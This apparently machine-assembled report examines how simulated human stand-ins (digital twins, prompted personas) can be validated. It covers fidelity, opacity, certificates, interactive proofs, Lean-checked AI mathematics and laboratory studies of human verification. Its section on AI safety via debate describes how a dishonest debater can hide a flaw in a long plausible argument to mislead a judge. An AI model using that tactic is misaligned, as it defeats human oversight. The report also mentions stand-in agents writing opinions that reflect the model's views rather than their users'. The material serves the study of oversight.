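# Validating opaque simulated reasoners that stand in for humans

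## What is a simulated stand-in, and what would it mean to validate one?

A simulated stand-in is a computer model whose answers someone uses in place of a person's. Most are language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, instructed to answer as a particular person or as a member of a particular group. The person or population a stand-in represents is its target. Pollsters, psychologists and designers of voting systems have tried stand-ins because people are slow and expensive to ask, and some cannot be asked at all. Nobody can yet look inside such a model and tell why it gave a particular answer, so a user's confidence in it has to come from external checks.

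A woman spends two hours telling an interviewer about her childhood, jobs, family and views on the state of the country. A researcher pastes the transcript into a language model's prompt, adds a proposal for a higher fuel tax, and asks the model how she would vote on it. The model answers "against". What would the researcher have to know before counting that as her vote?

Parts of this case already exist. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's language model, and told it to answer as that person would. The questions came mostly from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, so the answers were not votes. *Large Language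 Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studied choices closer to votes. In 2022, volunteers in Brazil chose between pairs of policies from a pool of 67, taken from the programmes of the two main presidential candidates. Six language models learned from some of those choices to predict others. They tended to do better than a rule that left-wingers always choose the left candidate's proposals and right-wingers the right candidate's. The models are now old (GPT-3.5 Turbo was one), so the result is best treated as historical.

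In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) study a public website of the same name, which they built. The site goes further and lets the stand-in act. An AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then joins debates while the user is away. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks candidate statements for the group's position. The user can correct any of this afterwards, but may not have known the debate was taking place.

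### Kinds of stand-in

The simplest kind is the prompted persona, in which the user gives a language model a short description of a person and asks how that person would respond. Park and colleagues tested one whose description listed only ideology, party, race, gender and age. A digital twin represents one real person and draws on that person's data. This data can include past survey answers and interview transcripts, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026). The woman's simulated vote comes from a digital twin, as do the synthetic polls in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), where each of several thousand survey panellists has an AI counterpart that answers the same questionnaire.

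Other researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on records of how people behaved. Centaur, the best-known example, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. SOCRATES, which *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes alongside Centaur, was fine-tuned on individual responses to experiments. Such models are usually meant to stand in for people in general, or for experiment participants in general.

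Two further kinds of stand-in mostly do not exist yet. A brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's function from its measured structure. An idealised reasoner would give the answer a person would reach with more information, more time and fewer mistakes, so its target is a hypothetical person whom nobody can interview.

### Correct, faithful, or alike in reasoning

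A questionnaire asks for the total discount when a shop takes 30% off a price and then another 20% off the reduced price. The correct answer is 44%, since a price of 100 falls to 70 and then to 56. The woman from the interview adds the two figures and writes 50%. A stand-in that also answers 50% is faithful to her, even though its answer is wrong.

Correctness is a matter of whether an output is true or solves the problem, whoever might have given it. Fidelity is how closely a stand-in's outputs match those the target gives or would give. On the discount question no answer can have both, and a software update that improves the model's arithmetic makes it a worse stand-in for her. On the fuel tax there may be nothing for correctness to get hold of: a vote has no answer key, and fidelity is all the researcher can ask for. (Even fidelity is a slightly blurred target, because people change their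 answers. Park and colleagues' participants gave the same reply two weeks later on 79.5% of the survey questions.)

Hullman and colleagues describe a group of studies that compare language models' choices with the predictions of economic theory and treat a close match as a sign of a good simulation. But these comparisons often show that the models conform to theories of rational choice better than people do. Park and colleagues saw this in five economic games played for real money. The simulated choices favoured the highest-earning option more than the participants' own choices did, and adding the interviews and survey answers did not reduce the gap. If people depart from the theory and the stand-in does not, its fit to the theory is evidence that it does not represent them faithfully.

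A third claim one might make about the stand-in that answers 50% is that it reasons as she does. It may add the two percentages, but it may also answer 50% because its training text contains many people making this mistake, or because she mentioned the same sale in her interview. Processes that agree on one question can differ on another, so a second question could separate these possibilities. If asked about two successive cuts of 50%, a model that mechanically adds will report a discount of 100%, whereas the woman will probably notice that this would make the item free and think again.

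Park and colleagues found at least two ways the model gets from an interview to an answer. Sometimes it retrieves an answer that the participant gave while talking about something else. The interviews state the answer to about one in ten scored questions. For about four in ten, they provide only a basis for inference. For example, a participant mentions being a full-time student, and the model infers that this person probably has no workplace supervisor. The student doesn't have to infer this, because people know whether they have a supervisor. The model can therefore give the same answer as the person through a different process, so evidence for fidelity is not yet evidence that the stand-in thinks like its target.

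### Opacity

The obstacle to validating a stand-in by looking inside it is what the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in his work on computer simulation in the 2000s, called epistemic opacity. On his 2009 definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the parts that bear on whether its result deserves belief. The same system may therefore be more opaque to a customer than to the engineers who trained it. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, applies the idea to language models that replace participants in psychology, and argues that opacity is a more serious problem there than in the older simulations Humphreys had in view, because nobody knows what such a model has learned in training or how it gets from a question to an answer. In this report,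 a stand-in is opaque if no available inspection would show why it produced a given output.

A simulated stand-in can be opaque for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The most mundane is withheld access. Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model, so researchers outside the company that made it can send it questions but cannot examine its workings. Park and colleagues warn that its behaviour may change between versions. They also found that the choice of model matters. With only demographic prompts, Opus 5.5 produced simulated answers that were bunched much more tightly than real answers, while the older GPT-4o showed little of this.

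A company could fix that by publishing its model. The makers of Qwen3.5-27B, which Park and colleagues also used, published theirs. But the model consists of some 27 billion numbers, and no one can follow an answer through them by hand. This opacity comes from the model's complexity, and better tools might reduce it.

The hardest obstacle is that no one knows how to map a model's internal states to reasons. A researcher could record every number the model computed in producing the answer "against" and still be unable to tell whether the answer came from the woman's remark about her long commute, from her party, or from what the model's training text suggests about voters in general. Brain emulations would very likely present the same problem, since even a complete wiring diagram would not show the reasons behind an answer.

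In one Habermolt debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with identical words, although nearly all of those agents had substantial notes on the people they represented. Low and colleagues take this as a hint that the opinions reflected the model's own tendencies rather than the users' views, but say they cannot isolate the step responsible. A user who read only the opinion written in her name could not have noticed the repetition.

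Philosophers disagree about whether trusting an opaque simulation requires understanding how it works. Reliabilists, among whom Flórez Sánchez cites Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018), hold that a user may rely on a simulation without this understanding if it has worked often enough under known conditions. Their opponents reply that a flawed procedure can reach right results, so they also want some account of the procedure. Flórez Sánchez thinks it too rigid to reject every use of simulated participants for lack of such an account, but careless to assume without further scrutiny that success in one mental domain carries over to another. Much seems to depend on whether the claim is about fidelity or process. A long record of matching answers is good evidence of fidelity on questions like those in the record, but weaker evidence about process, for the reason given in the discount example.

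### Verification, validation and the stated use

Verification means checking one output against an independent standard. Anyone with a pencil can verify that the total discount is 44%. To verify that the woman would vote against the fuel tax, the researcher would have to ask her, and then would no longer need the stand-in. (Simulation engineers use "verification" for something else, checking that a program's code correctly implements the model its designers had in mind.)

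Validation means gathering evidence that a stand-in's outputs, over many questions, are good enough for a stated use. This usually involves comparing its answers with human answers where they exist, and inferring from the results how well it performs where they don't. The use has to be stated because the same errors can be harmless in one use and disqualifying in another.

Imagine digital twins of a thousand voters that get 200 votes on a fuel tax wrong, 100 in each direction. They forecast the result perfectly because the errors cancel, but they would be unacceptable as a way of casting votes, since 200 people would have a vote on record that they would not have cast. Suppose a second set of twins gets only 100 votes wrong, all in favour of the tax. They represent individuals better but forecast the result much worse, because their errors raise support for the tax by ten percentage points.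 Park and colleagues warn that accuracy for individuals does not guarantee fidelity for a population. Low and colleagues mention another standard, which Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025, that a digital representative should bring about the same collective outcome that the person would have reached by taking part. By that standard, a wrong vote that doesn't change the outcome is not a failure, which many voters would find hard to accept.

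Research uses divide in the same way. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with both the participants and their simulations. The sizes of the simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones (r = 0.92 for simulations with interview and survey data), but the simulations overstated them by a median factor of 4.9. Researchers could perhaps use such simulations to predict which of several interventions is likely to have the largest effect, though five experiments are thin evidence. They could not rely on the simulated effects to decide how many participants to recruit, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. An effect overstated 4.9 times would suggest a sample about 24 times too small.

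The amount of evidence needed to validate a stand-in also depends on how researchers use its results. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Some researchers simulate first, then test the promising ideas on people. A bad stand-in wastes their time, but they still base their conclusions on human data. Others test a stand-in on some human data, then use it to replace people in related studies, so its errors directly affect their conclusions. Pollsters who want to publish a synthetic poll as public opinion are taking the second approach. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Pew Research Center judged its twins inadequate for that purpose, with estimates that missed the human results by 12 percentage points on average.

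### People are opaque too

One might object that no human meets the standard set here for stand-ins. Nobody can inspect the woman's reasons either, and her own account of them may be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking members of the public to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked why, no one mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

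Yet people rely on one another all the time, and on experts whose reasoning they could not follow. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records, which he thought might be the best guide.

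A stand-in can build a track record faster than any person can. However, the record applies only to a particular model with a particular prompt, and an update can change the model without changing its name. Agreement among stand-ins is weaker evidence than agreement among people. Goldman pointed out that extra voices add little if they merely repeat one source, and language models learn from overlapping text. On Habermolt, agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as the platform's own agents did. The relevant interests are those of whoever builds, sells or tests the stand-in. Three members of Park's team disclose that they later co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

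A language model has none of the shared human nature that people take for granted in each other. A stranger who answers ten questions sensibly will very probably answer the eleventh in a recognisably human way, because she has the same kind of brain and body as her questioner and grew up among people. She may be mistaken or dishonest, but mostly in familiar ways. Ten good answers from a language model don't give the same assurance about the eleventh. (A brain emulation might give some of it, but only with evidence that the copy works as the original did.) In Park and colleagues' study, for example, interviews and survey answers made the simulations clearly better at predicting what people would say about politics, religion and family. But when the same people played for money, none of the prompted simulations predicted their choices more closely than a guess that everyone would behave like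 the average participant.

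## Can an answer be verified without knowing how it was reached?

Some answers can be verified without knowing how they were reached. Suppose a user asks a language model whether 8,633 is a prime number and the model answers "no". That answer alone gives her little reason to believe it. If the model adds that 8,633 = 89 × 97, she can confirm the answer with one multiplication, which is less work than searching through possible divisors to find the factors. It makes no difference whether the model got the factors from sound reasoning, a memorised table or a lucky guess. Extra output that makes an answer easy to verify is called a certificate.

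A certificate bears only on correctness, not on fidelity. The woman from the interview might well have guessed that 8,633 is prime.

### Checks that cost less than the work

Some answers are easy to check even without a certificate. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) without multiplying them. Each entry in the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B, so the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications for two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices.

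Suppose someone hands over a table C and claims that it equals AB. The checker tosses a coin for each column of C and records the results as a list r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, by adding up the columns of B where r has a one, and then multiplies A by the resulting list. She also multiplies C by r. If C is right, the two final lists agree whatever r is, because A(Br) = (AB)r, so if they differ, C is wrong.

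For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the claimed product C has 13 in place of 12. With r = (0, 1), Br is (0, 3) and A(Br) is (6, 12), while Cr is (6, 13), so the check detects the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (4, 10), so the check misses the error, because the zero in r multiplies the column of C that contains the wrong entry.

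A round misses a single wrong entry whenever the coin for its column comes up zero, which happens with probability 1/2. Additional wrong entries can't raise the chance of a miss above 1/2, because for any wrong entry, once the checker has tossed the coins for all the other columns, at most one of the two results of the remaining coin can make the errors in that row cancel out. With fresh coins each round, a wrong product passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. For the large tables, those 20 rounds take about 20 million multiplications and some additions, far less than a billion.

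The checker must be able to add, multiply and toss coins whose results the supplier of C cannot predict. A supplier who knew r in advance could put all the errors in columns of C that correspond to zeros in r. The check gives her a guarantee about this particular C, whoever or whatever produced it, so she doesn't need to know the supplier's track record or assume that the supplier is honest.

### From checking answers to questioning a prover

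Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan made this into a general theory in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their program checker tests a program's answer on one input, and may run the same program on other inputs to do so. If the program is right on every input, the checker almost always passes it. If the program is wrong on the input being checked, the checker almost always reports a bug. If the program is right on that input but wrong elsewhere, either verdict is allowed. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker's own work to take less time than the program's, so that it could not solve the problem again and perhaps repeat the same mistake.

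One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. The networks could be two railway maps with different station names. If the program answers "same", the checker can use it to build a certificate, which is a complete matching between the stations. The checker adds a distinctive branch line to one station on each map and runs the program again to find out whether those two stations can correspond. It repeats this station by station until the matching is complete, then checks line by line that matched stations are connected in the same way on both maps.

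If the program answers "different", there is no matching to inspect, so the checker tosses a coin to pick one of the maps, scrambles its names and layout, and asks the program whether the scrambled map shows the same network as the first map. If the networks differ, a correct program answers "same" exactly when the coin picked the first map. If the networks are the same, the scrambled map gives no information about the coin toss, so the program can match the coin only half the time. With twenty such questions, a wrong "different" has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

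Blum and Kannan assumed that the program's answer to a question doesn't depend on what anyone asked it before. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, drop that assumption. A verifier with modest computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power, remember every question and lie. The procedure must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability, and sound, meaning that any prover has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one. The coin test with the railway maps meets both conditions, as long as the prover can't see the coin.

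Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. These problems include deciding who wins from a given position in many board games, for which nobody knows a short written proof. But the verifier still needs an exactly stated claim to check, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can build an honest prover, which may need more computation than is available.

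Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum asked in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) whether a model could learn to be such a prover. They trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer to a simple program. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21. The model must also supply two integers, here −3 and 7, for which −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. The program checks this equation and that 21 divides both numbers. These checks suffice because any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide 21, so no common divisor can exceed 21.

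The model learned to give the right divisor for nearly all inputs. After training on examples of successful proofs, it could prove its answer about 60% of the time. When the examples also showed intermediate steps of the calculation, this rose to 96%. These success rates are averages over the kind of question in the tests, and could be lower for other kinds. But the checking program is sound for every input, so a user who accepts only proved answers will not accept a wrong one, even if the model has become much worse since its tests.

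### Machine-checked proof

A written mathematical proof is a kind of certificate, but checking one can take experts months. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer do the checking. The author writes the statement and the proof in full formal detail, and a small program at Lean's core, the kernel, tests each step against fixed rules of logic. A reader who trusts the kernel can accept the proof without trusting its author or being able to follow the reasoning.

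This question became practical on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, came from a test in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs". The Free Press Journal article also reports OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a Lean version could contain issues. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

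The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* takes these figures from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that outside experts found the error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit. According to Infobae, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven of them relevant and found only one formally verified.

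Even with a complete Lean proof, people have to check that the formal statement matches what its author intended, because the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes that statement. Suppose an accountant wants to prove that withdrawals can never push a fund below zero, and she represents the balance as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. The theorem "the balance is at least zero" therefore has a one-line proof, which the kernel accepts even though withdrawals could still push the real fund below zero.

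Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. For an earlier set of OpenAI results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read in place of 249 pages. It is safer to fix the statement before any AI system sees it. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes such a test, with 68 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems are already in Lean, and an AI system has to prove or disprove them as they stand.

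If the formal statement is right, a reader can be confident that the theorem is true, but the paper that comes with it may still be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put the argument into Lean. It found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted this proof, and anyone who took that as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

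Bastounis and colleagues found similar gaps in a much more prominent case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It published both a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of one function by those of another, using four additional orders of derivative. The closest Lean theorem uses five, so it is weaker. Another bound has a different formula and a different argument in Lean.

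The authors say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If the code does contain a solution, the result stands, but the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other because it is the only version most mathematicians can learn from.

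A Lean proof is about the strongest evidence a stand-in could offer that its answer is correct, but it hardly shows that the stand-in reasons as a particular mathematician would. A model might guess a theorem from its resemblance to others and then find a formal proof by long trial and error.

### When there is no certificate

In February 2026 OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the correctness of proofs for such problems as "hard to establish without expert review". After hearing from experts, the company believed at least five of its ten attempts were likely correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

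Sometimes outsiders cannot examine even the answer itself. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of modern physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the proof is public, other mathematicians can only judge how far to trust the people who vouch for it.

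Policy advice is harder to verify than mathematics, where people agree on what counts as a proof. Suppose a stand-in for a panel of economists recommends a fuel tax with a rebate for poorer households. To judge this advice, a minister would need to know how much people will cut their driving over several years and what they would have done without the tax. She would also have to weigh cleaner air against the cost to people who cannot do without a car. The evidence will arrive long after the decision, and nobody will ever observe the same country without the tax. The stand-in can explain its reasoning, but a persuasive explanation doesn't verify the answer, because wrong answers can have persuasive explanations too.

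Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to judge such answers in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the systems for winning. Suppose one system argues that the tax will reduce traffic and cites a study. The other objects that the study covered only a city with an underground railway. The first replies that it also covered three towns without one. The judge could never have assessed the whole literature on fuel taxes, but by disputing one point at a time, the debaters have narrowed the question to whether the study covered those three towns, which she can check by opening it.

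The mathematical case for debate resembles the one for interactive proofs. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments can reach the right answer on the same very large class of problems that Shamir identified. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from only six pixels of each picture. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one of them honest, took turns choosing them. The debaters could not misreport the pixels, a protection that a judge of policy arguments often lacks.

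Debate therefore depends on the judge deciding the last small question correctly and having no bias that one side can exploit. It also depends on a true answer being easier to defend than a false one. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this last assumption can fail. A dishonest debater offers a long chain of plausible steps with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake. The judge can't distinguish this from a sound argument disputed by a stubborn opponent.

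*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) presents a form of debate designed to deal with this problem. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. A second system, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, but doesn't have to find the faulty one. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a question simple enough for the judge.

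Suppose a dishonest prover offers an argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the conclusion has a probability of only about 37%. To raise that probability, the prover must show that particular estimates are too low, which it can't reliably do if it can't tell the good steps from the bad one either. But an honest prover with a true conclusion and 100 steps with the same estimates would also end up at about 37%. The proof therefore assumes that true answers have arguments that survive small errors in the estimates, and it still assumes a judge who gets the simple questions right. The theorem is about idealised players and leaves open how well real people would do as judges.

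### How well people check

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who lacked the expertise to answer the test questions themselves. Each participant got 48 questions with two possible answers, covering contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were right most of the time but not always, and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into.

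Participants with the suggestions got 73% of the questions right and those without got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right on 75%. A participant who accepted every answer without doing any research would have done slightly better than the average participant who spent 20 minutes on each question.

The research helped somewhat, since people moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, but they moved towards it in both cases. Many seem to have grown more confident when they found nothing that contradicted the model. One participant wrote about a legal question that GPT-4 got wrong, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The suggestions weren't much help either. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to steer a layperson towards the right answer.

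Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which found that people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who sent none did best. This suggests that people simply gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

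Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-choice questions. If she guesses the rest, she scores 70 on average. A model that is right on 75% of the questions she knows and 75% of those she doesn't scores 75. With that strategy, she answers her 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, so she scores 40 + 45 = 85, better than either alone. But she has caught none of the model's errors on those 60 questions, and once the model also gets all of her 40 right, she adds nothing. The other half of Bowman's experiment did not show this pattern. People there had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time, so they could seldom have known the answer unaided.

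The study is clearly limited because GPT-4 is now an old model and the participants judged a single written answer rather than a debate with several rounds. An earlier experiment by the same group included a very simple form of debate, in which people saw one argument for each answer. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. Other researchers have found that debate helps human judges more than a lone AI adviser does when the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test, with human judges and a leading model, in which such a method beat an adviser that argues for its own best answer. That comparison is harder and closer to how people use these systems.

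Judges with more expertise are better able to verify an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering and produced a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and researchers who have already answered a question their own way may not be neutral judges of another answer. But because they have done the work themselves, they are also the people most likely to notice that a competent-looking paper has missed the point. Checking an answer this way takes a lot of effort, since someone has to do the research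 first.

### Can one outsource what one cannot evaluate?

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023) argues that people who couldn't do a piece of intellectual work themselves will, by default, fail to get someone else to do it well. They can't tell good work from work that only looks good, so they tend to receive the latter.

A commenter, Jonathan Paulson, replied that this proves far too much, because most office work consists of delegation of this sort. No single person could design an iPhone or an airliner, yet both work. He argued that people manage this because it is often easier to become confident that work is correct than to do it. johnswentworth answered that when delegation succeeds, it is usually because the client could have done the job, is buying a standard product, or only wants to keep up appearances. Patients are poor judges of medicine,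 for instance, but doctors can tell to some extent when a colleague gets it wrong.

Freivalds' test shows that a person can check the result of a task she couldn't do herself. With a pencil and a coin to flip, she can verify a matrix product she could never have computed. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, gave less mathematical examples. Developing a COVID-19 vaccine took great expertise, but an ordinary trial could show that it worked. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine at any price, partly because nobody in his day had a standard way to tell whether a medicine worked. On this view, a client who can test the result doesn't need to share the expert's skill.

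A client can usually test only part of what she wants. johnswentworth mentions an uncle in the septic-tank business who hired someone to write an app for keeping track of his customers. It came out slow and full of bugs. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that the uncle didn't need to be a programmer to notice. But he probably would need to be one, or to hire one, to notice if the app stored his customers' details where anyone could read them. Policy advice has more of these hidden faults than obvious ones. The minister can see whether a report on the fuel tax is clear and cites real studies, but a stand-in can produce such a report even if its conclusion is wrong.

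The argument therefore seems right about work whose failures neither the client nor anyone she can call on would detect, but wrong as a general claim about delegation. The experiments fit this reading. Laypeople with a web browser and 20 minutes missed GPT-4's errors in law and surgery, while the agents' papers did not get past researchers who had already studied the same questions. So, as DirectedEvolution noted, handing the work to humans instead of machines doesn't help if nobody can tell whether a proposed solution works. Human experts have things that a new model lacks, such as colleagues who know their work and a licence they can lose, but these help only if somebody eventually notices the mistakes.

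Voting by digital twin reverses the client's usual position, because the woman from the interview is the expert on how she would vote and could have done the whole job herself. If her twin drafts an opinion in her name, as the agents on the debating website Habermolt do, she can read it faster than she could write her own. But the machine would already have given its answer, and in that situation Recchia's participants drifted towards GPT-4 whether it was right or wrong. Her case may differ, since their questions had correct answers and people may hold on more firmly to their own opinions than to their guesses about the law of evidence. If she drifts in the same way, though, her approval of the draft will overstate how well it matches what she would have written unprompted.

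## Does the stand-in answer as the people it represents would?

Having the woman and her twin answer the same questions separately, then comparing their answers, is a fairer test than asking her to approve the twin's draft. Researchers have done this with thousands of people. Two overlapping teams reached quite different verdicts on twins built from the same data. The teams differed mainly in what they counted as a match.

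### Three levels of fidelity

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla rate two policies from 0 to 100. They give the first policy 80, 70 and 90, and the second 20, 30 and 10. The item mean, the average human answer to one question, is 80 for the first policy and 20 for the second.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels of fidelity. A stand-in has item-mean fidelity if its average answer to each question matches the human average. It has distributional fidelity if its answers also have the same spread and shape around that average as people's answers. It has individual fidelity if each simulated person also departs from the average in the same direction and by the same amount as the person it represents.

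If a stand-in predicts all six ratings perfectly but a clerical error gives Bob's predictions to Ann, Carla's to Bob and Ann's to Carla, the predictions for the first policy are still 70, 80 and 90. The average and the spread are exactly right, so a pollster would get the same results, but each person would be recorded as holding someone else's opinions.

A stand-in with no information about individuals could predict 80 and 20 for all three. It would be exactly right about Ann and 10 points out on each of the other four ratings. Its average error would be 6.7 points, so its accuracy score would be 93.3 out of 100. Its predictions would also correlate with the six ratings at about 0.96, because they are high for the policy everyone likes and low for the one nobody likes. The shuffled predictions score only 86.7, even though they reproduce the full range of opinion. So a stand-in can get a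 high accuracy score without any information about individuals, and adjusting it to raise that score may push it towards giving everyone the average answer.

Computing a separate correlation for each question avoids this problem. Predicting 80 for everybody on the first policy earns no credit, because it doesn't distinguish Bob from Carla.

### The test-retest ceiling

People sometimes change their answers, so researchers ask the same people the same questions twice. They treat the rate of agreement between the two sets of answers as a test-retest ceiling, an estimate of the best score any predictor could reach.

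The best-known result of this kind comes from the first version of Park and colleagues' study, published in 2024. The interview-based agents matched 68.85% of the participants' answers to the General Social Survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81.25% of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 85% "normalised accuracy" that later papers often cite.

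It is easy to read this as saying that the interviews captured 85% of what there was to know about people's views. But a stand-in that knows nothing would not score zero. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put more than 500 questions to 2,058 Americans in four rounds, the last of which repeated 88 earlier questions. They gave a language model each person's other answers and had it predict those 88. The twins scored 71.7% and the participants' own repeated answers 81.7%, for a ratio of about 88%. Random guessing scored 59.2%, which is already 72% of the ceiling. (On numerical questions a guess gets partial credit for being close.)

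The ceiling is also not a strict limit, because a model can predict some people's answers more reliably than they repeat them. Suppose an undecided voter has a 70% chance of saying "for" each time she is asked about the fuel tax. Her answers on two occasions will agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a model that knows only which way she leans, and so always predicts "for", will be right 70% of the time.

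### The same twins in new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a later, harder test by a team that included several of the Twin-2K-500 researchers. Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same panel to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Each twin was the language model GPT-4.1 with one participant's full survey record in its prompt.

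The twins averaged 74.8% accuracy. The same model scored 74.6% with only 14 demographic facts about each person, a difference that could easily be chance, and 73.4% with no information about the person. The correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones, averaged over outcomes, was 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. With demographic facts alone, it was 0.145.

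The full record improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. If twins based on demographics give 3 for both, each is one point out. If twins based on the full record give 3 and 5, each is still one point out, but they now show who feels less in control. The correlation can therefore be perfect even when every answer is wrong. Such a correlation shows that stand-ins can rank people, which is enough for finding likely buyers of a product but not for voting on people's behalf.

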